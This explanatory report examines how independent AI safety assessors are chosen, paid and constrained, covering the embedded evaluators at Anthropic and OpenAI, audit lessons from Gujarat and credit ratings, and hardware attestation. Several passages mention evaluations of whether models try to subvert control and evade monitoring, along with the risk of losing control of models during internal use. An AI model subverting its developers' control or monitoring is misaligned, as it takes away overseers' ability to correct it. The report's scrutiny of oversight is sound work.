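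A look-back period only requires disclosure, while a cooling-off period bars people from certain work until some time has passed. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law from 2002, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit at the firm within the previous year. In AI, long cooling-off periods would exclude many knowledgeable assessors, because many of the people who understand how a leading developer trains and monitors its models learned it by working for one. A look-back period excludes no one and takes almost no effort, so the Forum has little reason not to add one.

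The second objection is that section 2.2 covers control by the assessed company but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an assessor that examines Anthropic, and the assessor would only have to disclose OpenAI's equity. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with two American heart associations, whose rules let a panellist with ties to a competing drug maker discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

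Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is an example of how complicated these ties can be. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control. According to a report cited in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but a developer that might buy its assessor has a potential financial tie to it that a list of current owners would not show.

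The objection is correct about AEF-1 here too. The September letter partly addresses it, because its first condition rules out ownership or governance by frontier AI companies in general, though a small investment like Anthropic's might not count as ownership. A competitor's stake in an assessor is more likely to make the assessor too harsh than too lenient, so it gives readers more reason to doubt the assessor's criticism than its praise.

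The third objection is about family, friends and colleagues. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister and then assesses that company. No specific item on the checklist would catch this. The general clause should, if the evaluator reads it honestly, but people tend to read general questions in their own favour, which is why specific ones exist. An item asking about close relatives would help. Friendships can probably be covered only by general statements like METR's.

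Disclosure can't solve the problem of future access, which the fourth objection raises. An evaluator may soften a finding because it fears the company won't invite it back. This can happen even if the company makes no threat, and choosing next year's evaluators is not "control" in the ordinary sense of section 2.2. Transluce's pilot, for example, lasts six weeks, and Transluce intends to follow up in early 2027 with a more complete assessment that has broader and deeper access. The two sides have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while the terms of its second are still open.

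The remedy is to arrange the next round before the first report is finished, or to sign a contract with a minimum term that the company can end only for stated reasons. The letter's fourth condition comes close to this, but the protections it lists cover lawsuits and funding, not access.

Finally, Bak-Coleman objects that people who fund assessors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor is neither the assessed company nor the assessor, so neither main clause clearly covers a donor's shares. How much this matters depends on how assessors are funded.

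Bak-Coleman blames these gaps on a failure to learn from older fields. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and around a third cite the Forum's own members, while medical journals need only a conflict-of-interest policy of about a page. The criticism of the drafting is fair, but AEF-1 still produces evidence that critics can use. Two of Bak-Coleman's three examples on employment rely on comparing a completed checklist with other public facts, and critics would have had less to compare if the assessor had published no checklist.

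### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Both companies have since published terms. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes agreements covering four organisations.

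OpenAI's general terms let all four publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The table shows how the details differ. The terms for Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from announcements that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Arrangement | Access and scope | Redaction, delay and veto |
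|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff, with company equipment and workspace, to assess risk | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Other evaluators at Anthropic, including SecureBio and Accenture | Less access than METR | More limited rights to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems, to assess whether models try to subvert control and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; it must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
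| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, to look for misaligned behaviour; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | General terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site; a handful of models and selected internal tests, to assess how good those tests are | Redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
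| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals, to help monitor and debug training | General terms; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the closest to the September letter. Anthropic held a veto over METR's earlier review, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that it can no longer block METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Redactions can remove much of the important evidence, as they did in METR's November assessment.

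Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. When a company advertises "independent evaluators with employee-like access", that may be true of only one of them, so it helps to check the terms that apply to the organisation that wrote the report.

At OpenAI, Transluce has editorial control of its report and can state publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will have access to at least one. This is a large exception because, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise while the company is using it internally, often long before release. Transluce could therefore find a serious problem in an unreleased model and be unable to publish it.

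The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above the company's managers will see them. That is valuable if the committee acts on the findings, but an insurer or a customer would have to trust that it does.

A different rule covers what OpenAI employees tell Apollo. If an employee says that a monitoring system often fails, Apollo can publish this only if it proves the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. (OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", but it isn't machine-checkable.) The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether complaints that Apollo can't prove independently become public evidence. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so a reader should count the refusals in the final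 report.

OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest, which are sensible grounds, but a company could use the same power to keep out its toughest critics. Transluce would make its report more convincing by stating whether OpenAI had rejected anyone.

Delaying publication is sometimes justified. If an assessor finds a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This can be reasonable for a flaw that OpenAI can fix, but it makes less sense when an assessor finds that a claim in a published safety report was wrong, because customers are relying on that claim in the meantime. The clinic should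 ask for a maximum delay in days, and for the assessor rather than the seller to decide when the period ends.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of the research group Nightingale objected that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with concerns may well decide not to raise them.

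A former OpenAI safety employee called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in the autumn. He may be bitter about being fired, but he knows better than most people what evaluators need.

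OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. One of its managers called the access "deep" and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

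The critics are right that OpenAI has not provided employee-like access. Transluce, which has no reason to belittle its own project, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and chose credible partners. He also thinks the terms plausibly satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI cited the accord in its announcement but did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

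Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be extremely useful to OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence for outsiders, because an organisation that helps to debug a training run and later assesses the resulting model is judging something it helped to make. Auditors call this a self-review threat, and it is one reason accounting firms may not keep the books of the companies they audit.

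### What the law requires

An assessor's independence will gradually become a legal matter as well as a contractual one. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

In the EU, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the rules for the most capable models. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to their own tests. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business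 days, and found nobody suitable.

Both exceptions could let a developer avoid outside evaluation, because the developer initially judges whether its new model is as safe as the old one and decides which evaluators are suitable. A relying party that sees no external evaluation should find out which exception the developer used and ask for its reasoning.

The code's protections for researchers who test models after release are more specific. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately accessing users' confidential data. Signatories also may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. The clinic could copy this limit into its own contract.

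How to define "qualified" and "independent" in practice is still under discussion. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the subject, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report. The report can inform later guidance but isn't legally binding.

Illinois goes further than California and New York. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. The annual requirement reduces one pressure on assessors, because a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can't stop having audits. It might still be able to change auditors, so readers of the 2029 audits should check whether the 2028 auditor returned and, if not, why. Neither the Illinois audits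 nor the EU code is likely to cover the company that sells the clinic its assistant.

### Government institutes and internal auditors

Private outside assessors, government institutes and developers' own staff all examine AI systems, and each has an advantage that the others lack.

A government institute doesn't need the developer's business, and it may be able to use secret information about threats that no private firm could see. Ten members, including the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya, coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network issued guidance for third-party evaluators. NAAIMES (2026) presents the guidance as a way to build shared methods across borders, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects it to make evaluations easier to compare. Easier comparison would also help a reader judge independence,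 because an assessor that always found fewer problems than others using the same method would stand out.

Governments have their own interests, however. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome bad news about its largest company, and one that uses a model for defence may keep a finding secret. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it refocused on the science of measurement. That change may be sensible, but it shows that a government can redirect an institute's work. Readers should ask who can stop an institute from publishing, as they would with a private assessor.

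Developers' internal teams have the best access to their models. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report by an industry group of leading AI companies, describes a typical arrangement in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can then confirm claims, add expertise and apply independent methods. There is a good case for this order, because employees can follow a model through months of training, know where the awkward data are, and don't need a contract to examine them.

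The obvious weakness of internal assessors is that they work for the company. An internal audit department is somewhat more independent than an internal testing team if it reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. The clinic could ask the seller who receives internal audit reports and who can dismiss the head of internal audit. If both are the executive in charge of the product, the reports are little more trustworthy than a policy statement.

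An outside assessor is most useful on questions where the company would prefer a particular answer. Internal staff can probably be trusted to count how many requests a server handled, but it is much harder for them to judge impartially whether to delay a product the company has already announced.

### Who checks the assessors

The clinic can't investigate the owners, contracts and friendships of every firm that sends it a report. In other industries, an accreditation body checks whether assessors are competent and impartial, and can withdraw their accreditation if they are not. US accounting firms that audit listed companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work and can punish them.

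AI assessors have no equivalent. Assessors wrote the AEF-1 standard for themselves, and the organisation that chairs the Forum also uses it to report on its own work. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a separate body to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. It said that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or on assessors that the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes also test models, but companies certainly do normally select their assessors.

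Such a body could follow an assessor across many reports, which no single reader can do. It could compare the assessor's verdicts with later incidents, rerun a sample of its tests, and check whether its findings became gentler before a contract was due for renewal. It could also check competence, since an independent assessor is of little use if it can't find the flaws. Hugging Face's head of policy has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

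Accreditation also has risks. If it came too early, it could lock in today's methods while the models keep changing, and the cost of applying might drive out the small, critical groups that companies find most troublesome. The accrediting body would also need to be independent, and the largest AI companies would have strong reasons to try to influence it. If it were a public body that published its inspection results, outsiders would at least have a single organization to watch.

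Accreditation can't make a company act on what an assessor finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes designing each evaluation to verify or falsify particular safety claims by the developer. This also makes the assessor's independence easier to judge, because readers can see whether any claim has ever failed.

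The clinic can apply a simple version of that test now by asking the assessor for its most recent report telling a paying client that something important was wrong. The assessor can remove the client's name. If it has examined fifty products and can't produce one such report, either none of them had an important fault, which is unlikely, or it has been passing flawed products.

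## Checking who pays the assessor

An assessor that never reports a serious fault may be afraid of losing its clients. The seller probably chose and paid the firm that examined the clinic's assistant. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, is standard in financial accounting and many other fields. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market for outside audits they knew of.

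A seller that receives a bad report can hire another assessor next year, and it can ask other sellers which assessors are easy to please. Strict assessors then lose work to lenient ones, even if nobody offers a bribe. Brundage and colleagues point out that the bias may also be unconscious. An assessor who hopes to renew a contract may sincerely decide that a borderline fault is minor.

### What an honest report costs the assessor

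Suppose the assessor has found a serious fault in the seller's assistant and is deciding whether to report it. The figures in this example are invented.

- The seller's annual fee is worth $100,000 after costs, and the assessor hopes to keep the contract for three more years.
- Reporting the fault raises the chance of losing the seller by 50 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.5 × $300,000, or $150,000.
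- A reputation for leniency would bring in other clients worth $100,000.
- If the assessor hides the fault, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out. That would cost it $1 million in damages and lost business, so the expected cost is $50,000.

The assessor therefore gains $200,000 by hiding the fault ($150,000 + $100,000 − $50,000). The table shows how this gain changes under different rules. In the re-checks, a second firm repeats a random fifth of all assessments and finds any hidden fault, which raises the chance of being caught from 5% to 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.8).

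| Arrangement | Business gained by hiding the fault | Expected cost of being caught | Net gain from hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller chooses and pays | $250,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Same, with a fixed fee | $250,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Same, with re-checks | $250,000 | $240,000 | $10,000 |
| Random assignment | $0 | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Random assignment and re-checks | $0 | $240,000 | −$240,000 |

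A fixed fee makes no difference here because the seller can still leave. The fee matters when competition has pushed the price below the cost of proper testing, because an assessor can then profit only by skipping tests.

Random assignment changes the assessor's best choice, because pleasing the seller no longer wins any business. But the seller could still reverse that choice with a bribe of slightly more than $50,000. Re-checks raise the necessary bribe to more than $240,000, provided that somebody punishes the assessors who are caught. If being caught cost the assessor only $100,000, a bribe of $25,000 would be enough even with both reforms.

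### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether such changes work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm that they hired and paid themselves. The rules already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could also lose its certificate for filing a false report.

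Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The researchers and the state regulator ran the experiment in 2009 and 2010, with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one, which made four changes:

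- **Assignment:** each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had picked at random.
- **Payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- **Re-checks:** engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

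Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the old system to measure their actual pollution. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particulates, an air pollutant, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

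Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came mainly from the changed incentives, rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

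About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than those in the old one. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% fall. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

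Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some of the changes to work poorly alone. For example, higher pay without re-checks might have given auditors more money for the same false reports.

The evidence that accuracy pay helped is weaker. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, but something else may have changed for those plants at the same time. The experiment is good evidence for the package, but it does not prove that a central fund makes assessors honest.

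Gujarat's next step also suggests that who pays the auditor may matter less than who chooses the auditor. J-PAL reports that in 2015 the state introduced software that assigns auditors at random, with plants paying a fixed price. The plants still pay, but they can no longer choose an easy auditor. The 80% reduction comes from the experiment, so the statewide scheme may not have done as well.

AI assessments would be harder to re-check than factory emissions. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment as the auditors. A second AI assessor would need the same version of the system, and even then two competent assessors could disagree about whether an answer was dangerous. Paying assessors for accuracy would be harder still, because it requires a trusted measurement to compare with theirs.

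Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable assessors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from, but Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organisations assessing frontier AI probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Some of these organisations specialise in one subject, such as deception or biological weapons, so they can't easily replace one another. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these would probably suit AI developers.

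### Credit ratings and website seals

Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Companies that issue debt usually pay for its rating, although investors rely on it. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the effects of this arrangement. In one, Griffin and Tang (2011) examined a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

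Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The study did not assign the payer at random, so the agencies' methods might explain part of the gap. But it is hard to see why a difference in method alone would make the gap grow when more business was at stake.

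The TRUSTe privacy seal had the same weakness. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) notes that the certifier earned a fee for certifying a website and nothing for turning one away. Edelman used automated tests to check about half a million popular websites for problems such as spam and spyware. Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

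These tests did not measure compliance with TRUSTe's own rules, which allowed a certified site to send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also advised the company that ran the tests. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This shows that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that the checking was good enough. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints and had not required any member to change anything as a result.

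A rival seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the websites it certified but examined them in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to show that sites with the seal were clearly more trustworthy than sites without one, but they suggest that a certificate isn't necessarily worthless because the audited party pays for it. The careful approach was less successful as a business. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 privacy certificates, and eventually stopped accepting new applicants to the programme.

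### How AI assessors are funded today

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that carried them out and their funders. Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves. Some outside evaluators received money from developers whose systems they helped to evaluate, and a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders appeared repeatedly. The mapping covers only disclosed funding, so it may miss some ties.

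"Funded by an AI company" can describe several arrangements, which put different kinds of pressure on an assessor.

Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates a fair market price. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, it accepts no separate grants or investments from them and excludes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, also charges developers, "to avoid subsidizing private actors", as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*. This is a fair point, since a donor might object to paying for safety work that a rich company could buy. But an assessor that charges a fee also risks losing a client if its findings displease the developer.

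Commercial auditors generally depend on fees from the organisations they assess. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises September's White House accord on AI for requiring independent assessments without defining independence or setting rules for conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the criticism is correct. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. These would help, but none would stop a developer from choosing its own assessor.

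An assessor may also sell other things to the same client. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It had raised money from investors and was building tools to monitor AI agents, which it intended to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. It may also evaluate some of these companies.

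Apollo keeps its product team separate and has reserved board seats for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. These precautions are sensible, but the first such director held only one of three seats. Readers of an Apollo report should still ask whether the assessed company buys Apollo's products. The September open letter on embedded evaluators would rule out significant business of this kind.

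**Free model access.** METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it "significant free tokens" for using their models. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them could disrupt work unrelated to the company under assessment. A cash value would help readers judge how much this matters. The research programme MATS provides one in *Financial Transparency*, which values its access to OpenAI's products at an estimated $120,000 in 2026.

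An assessor funded by donations has no client to lose, but its donor may own part of the company being assessed. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. People comparing SaferAI's ratings of Anthropic and a competitor would want to know this, though it doesn't show that SaferAI favours Anthropic.

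METR's rules on donors have become stricter. Its founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It names many of its supporters, including foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, but its funding page does not list what each gave. Epoch AI's *Support Us* is a better model of disclosure because it gives a date and an amount for every donation of $70,000 or more, although it doesn't show what the donors own.

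Transluce also seeks donations. Its *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* describes Transluce as a non-profit whose systems developers have used to align models such as Claude 4. If an assessor's tools helped to build a model, readers should find out whether the developer paid for them. Non-profit status limits what an organisation may do with a surplus, but the organisation can still receive income from the companies it assesses.

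**Pay that depends on findings** is the most dangerous arrangement and the easiest to ban. Apollo refuses it, and the ethics code for accountants forbids it in audits. A contract can create the same incentive without mentioning a bonus. If a seller pays $10,000 for testing and another $40,000 for the certificate when the system passes, most of the money depends on the result. Gujarat's accuracy pay was different because auditors earned more when their readings matched the re-check, whether those readings were good or bad for the plant.

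### How much income from one client is too much

The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants limits how much financial auditors may depend on one client. If an audit client such as a listed company provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the client's board or audit committee. It must also consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before it gives an opinion. After five years in a row, it normally has to stop auditing that client. For smaller private clients, the threshold is 30% over five years, after which the firm must consider an outside review.

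EU law requires audit firms to discuss their independence with a listed client's audit committee if that client provides more than 15% of the firm's total fees for three years in a row. It also caps the fees for most other services an auditor sells to a listed client at 70% of the average audit fees that client pays.

Under these limits, the audited company still pays the assessor, but the assessor loses less if one client leaves. In the invented example, the seller's fee would exceed 15% of the assessor's income if the assessor earned less than about $667,000 a year. A firm that small might also have few other clients to lose if somebody caught it hiding a fault, so the threat of exposure would deter it less.

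Assessors that specialise in the largest AI developers would struggle to meet the 15% limit. A firm with only such clients, all paying equal fees, would need at least seven of them. An assessor that exceeds the limit isn't necessarily biased, but readers of its reports should expect other, stronger protections, such as a long contract that the developer can't easily end. The clinic can ask any assessor what share of last year's income came from the seller, including payments for other services.

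### Who else could pay

No single alternative to having the auditee pay the assessor solves every problem. Brundage and colleagues discuss several but recommend none, because there is little empirical evidence on how well they work. They call for research on these alternatives and think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

Philanthropy already funds much of the work and lets assessors investigate questions no company would pay for. But donors can change their priorities, and in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support a large system. An assessor that doesn't depend on a developer for money may still require that developer's permission to see anything confidential.

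Koivula and Tlaie instead propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit that selects and pays assessors. They suggest each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. The fund's income would grow with the industry, and no assessor would depend directly on the company it examined.

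The industry as a whole would still pay for its own scrutiny. If contributions are voluntary and one company supplies a third of the money, the fund's managers have a strong reason to keep that company happy. A compulsory levy would stop companies from threatening to leave the fund, but it would require a law. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period. This would limit cosy relationships, but false reports were common in Gujarat's original system, which also had a rotation rule.

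The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed in September comes closer to the Gujarat reforms. This federal body would accredit assessors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign the assessors itself. Neutral assignment is the most promising part, since it removes the reward for leniency. The opt-in is a weakness because a company that expects a bad result can stay out. The Federation also acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have made US agencies less independent of politics. A clearinghouse would need protection from the government as well as from AI companies.

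Insurers have a more direct interest in accurate findings, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. An insurer that covers the clinic against dosing errors would want to know how often they happen, and could offer a lower premium to clinics whose assistant passes a test by an assessor the insurer chose. This works best for frequent, measurable losses. Koivula and Tlaie warn that the worst AI risks may be global and therefore hard to insure. An insurer whose policy pays at most $5 million also has little financial reason to investigate whether the damage could reach $5 billion. Strong liability laws would help by making developers responsible for more of the harm, which would give them a reason to buy cover.

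Customers bear many of the harms, so they have good reason to hire a strict assessor, but each would like somebody else to pay. A $100,000 assessment is too expensive for one clinic but would cost 200 clinics only $500 each. A professional association could collect the money and choose the assessor. The seller would still have to give the assessor access, which it is more likely to do if 200 sales depend on it.

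Governments can pay for assessments and also compel access by law. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), drew on audit systems in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. They describe auditors chosen by the audited party as "lenient for re-selection" and say that auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work if they want to be chosen again.

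Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests and leave much of the other work to private assessors under public oversight. They expect this might require hundreds of government staff in a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US. Their study compares how audit systems are organised and does not measure which ones catch the most faults, so it offers weaker support for a particular design than the Gujarat experiment does. Public funding also has political risks, because a government can cut the budget of an assessor that obstructs it.

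The clinic could copy parts of the Gujarat system without waiting for any of this. It could list three qualified assessors, pick one at random and have the seller pay a fixed fee before the work begins. A second firm could then repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the assistant, without telling the first firm in advance which ones. One small clinic probably can't persuade a seller to agree to this, but a hospital group or an insurer that covers hundreds of clinics might.

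## Verifying a hardware attestation

The clinic can check a few facts about the assistant without having to choose or pay an assessor. Before it sends a patient's message, the clinic's own software can find out which program the seller's server started, provided the server has suitable hardware. This replaces trust in the seller with trust in a chip maker. It works only for the narrow facts that the hardware covers, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers broke several of the hardware protections it relies on.

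### Hashes, signatures and TEEs

A hash, the kind of fingerprint that identified attachments in the email example, is a short number, often 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash when a modern hash function is used, so two people can confirm that they have the same ten-gigabyte program by comparing their 64-character hashes.

A digital signature, such as one on a signed log, is made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but a thief who copies the private key can make signatures that pass the same check.

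Whoever operates a server can normally read everything in its memory. On a rented server, that includes the cloud company, which controls the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones). A trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine and stops the hypervisor from reading or changing it.

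Intel's current version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP and Amazon's is Nitro Enclaves. Nvidia offers similar protection on its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Intel also has an older version, SGX, which it will phase out in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The industry sells these products as "confidential computing".

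### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the seller runs the assistant in a TEE and the clinic wants to check it.

1. **Measurement.** When the protected machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software it loads and folds the hashes into one value. If the value so far is m, loading a component c changes it to H(m followed by H(c)), where H is the hash function. Replacing, removing or reordering any component changes the final value, which is the measurement.
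2. **Challenge.** The clinic's software generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
3. **Report.** The processor puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The report usually also contains a public key that the program inside the TEE has just created.
4. **Checks.** The clinic's software checks the signature, the nonce and the measurement.
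5. **Sending.** If everything matches, the clinic's software encrypts the patient's message so that only the holder of the key in the report can read it.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the same three checks. The table adds a fourth item, the key in the report, and shows which trick each item prevents and whom the clinic still has to trust.

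| Item | Trick it prevents | Whom the clinic still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Signature chain | The seller writes its own report on an ordinary computer | The chip maker, and the secrecy of every key it has certified |
| Nonce | The seller replays yesterday's genuine report after changing the software | The clinic's own random-number generator |
| Measurement | The seller runs a different program | Whoever supplied the reference value |
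| Key in the report | Somebody between the clinic and the server reads the message | The designers of the connection protocol |

The last item is less reliable than it looks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented an attack in which the user verifies a legitimate server but encrypts data for a malicious one. Attested TLS confirms which software is running but not where the server is.

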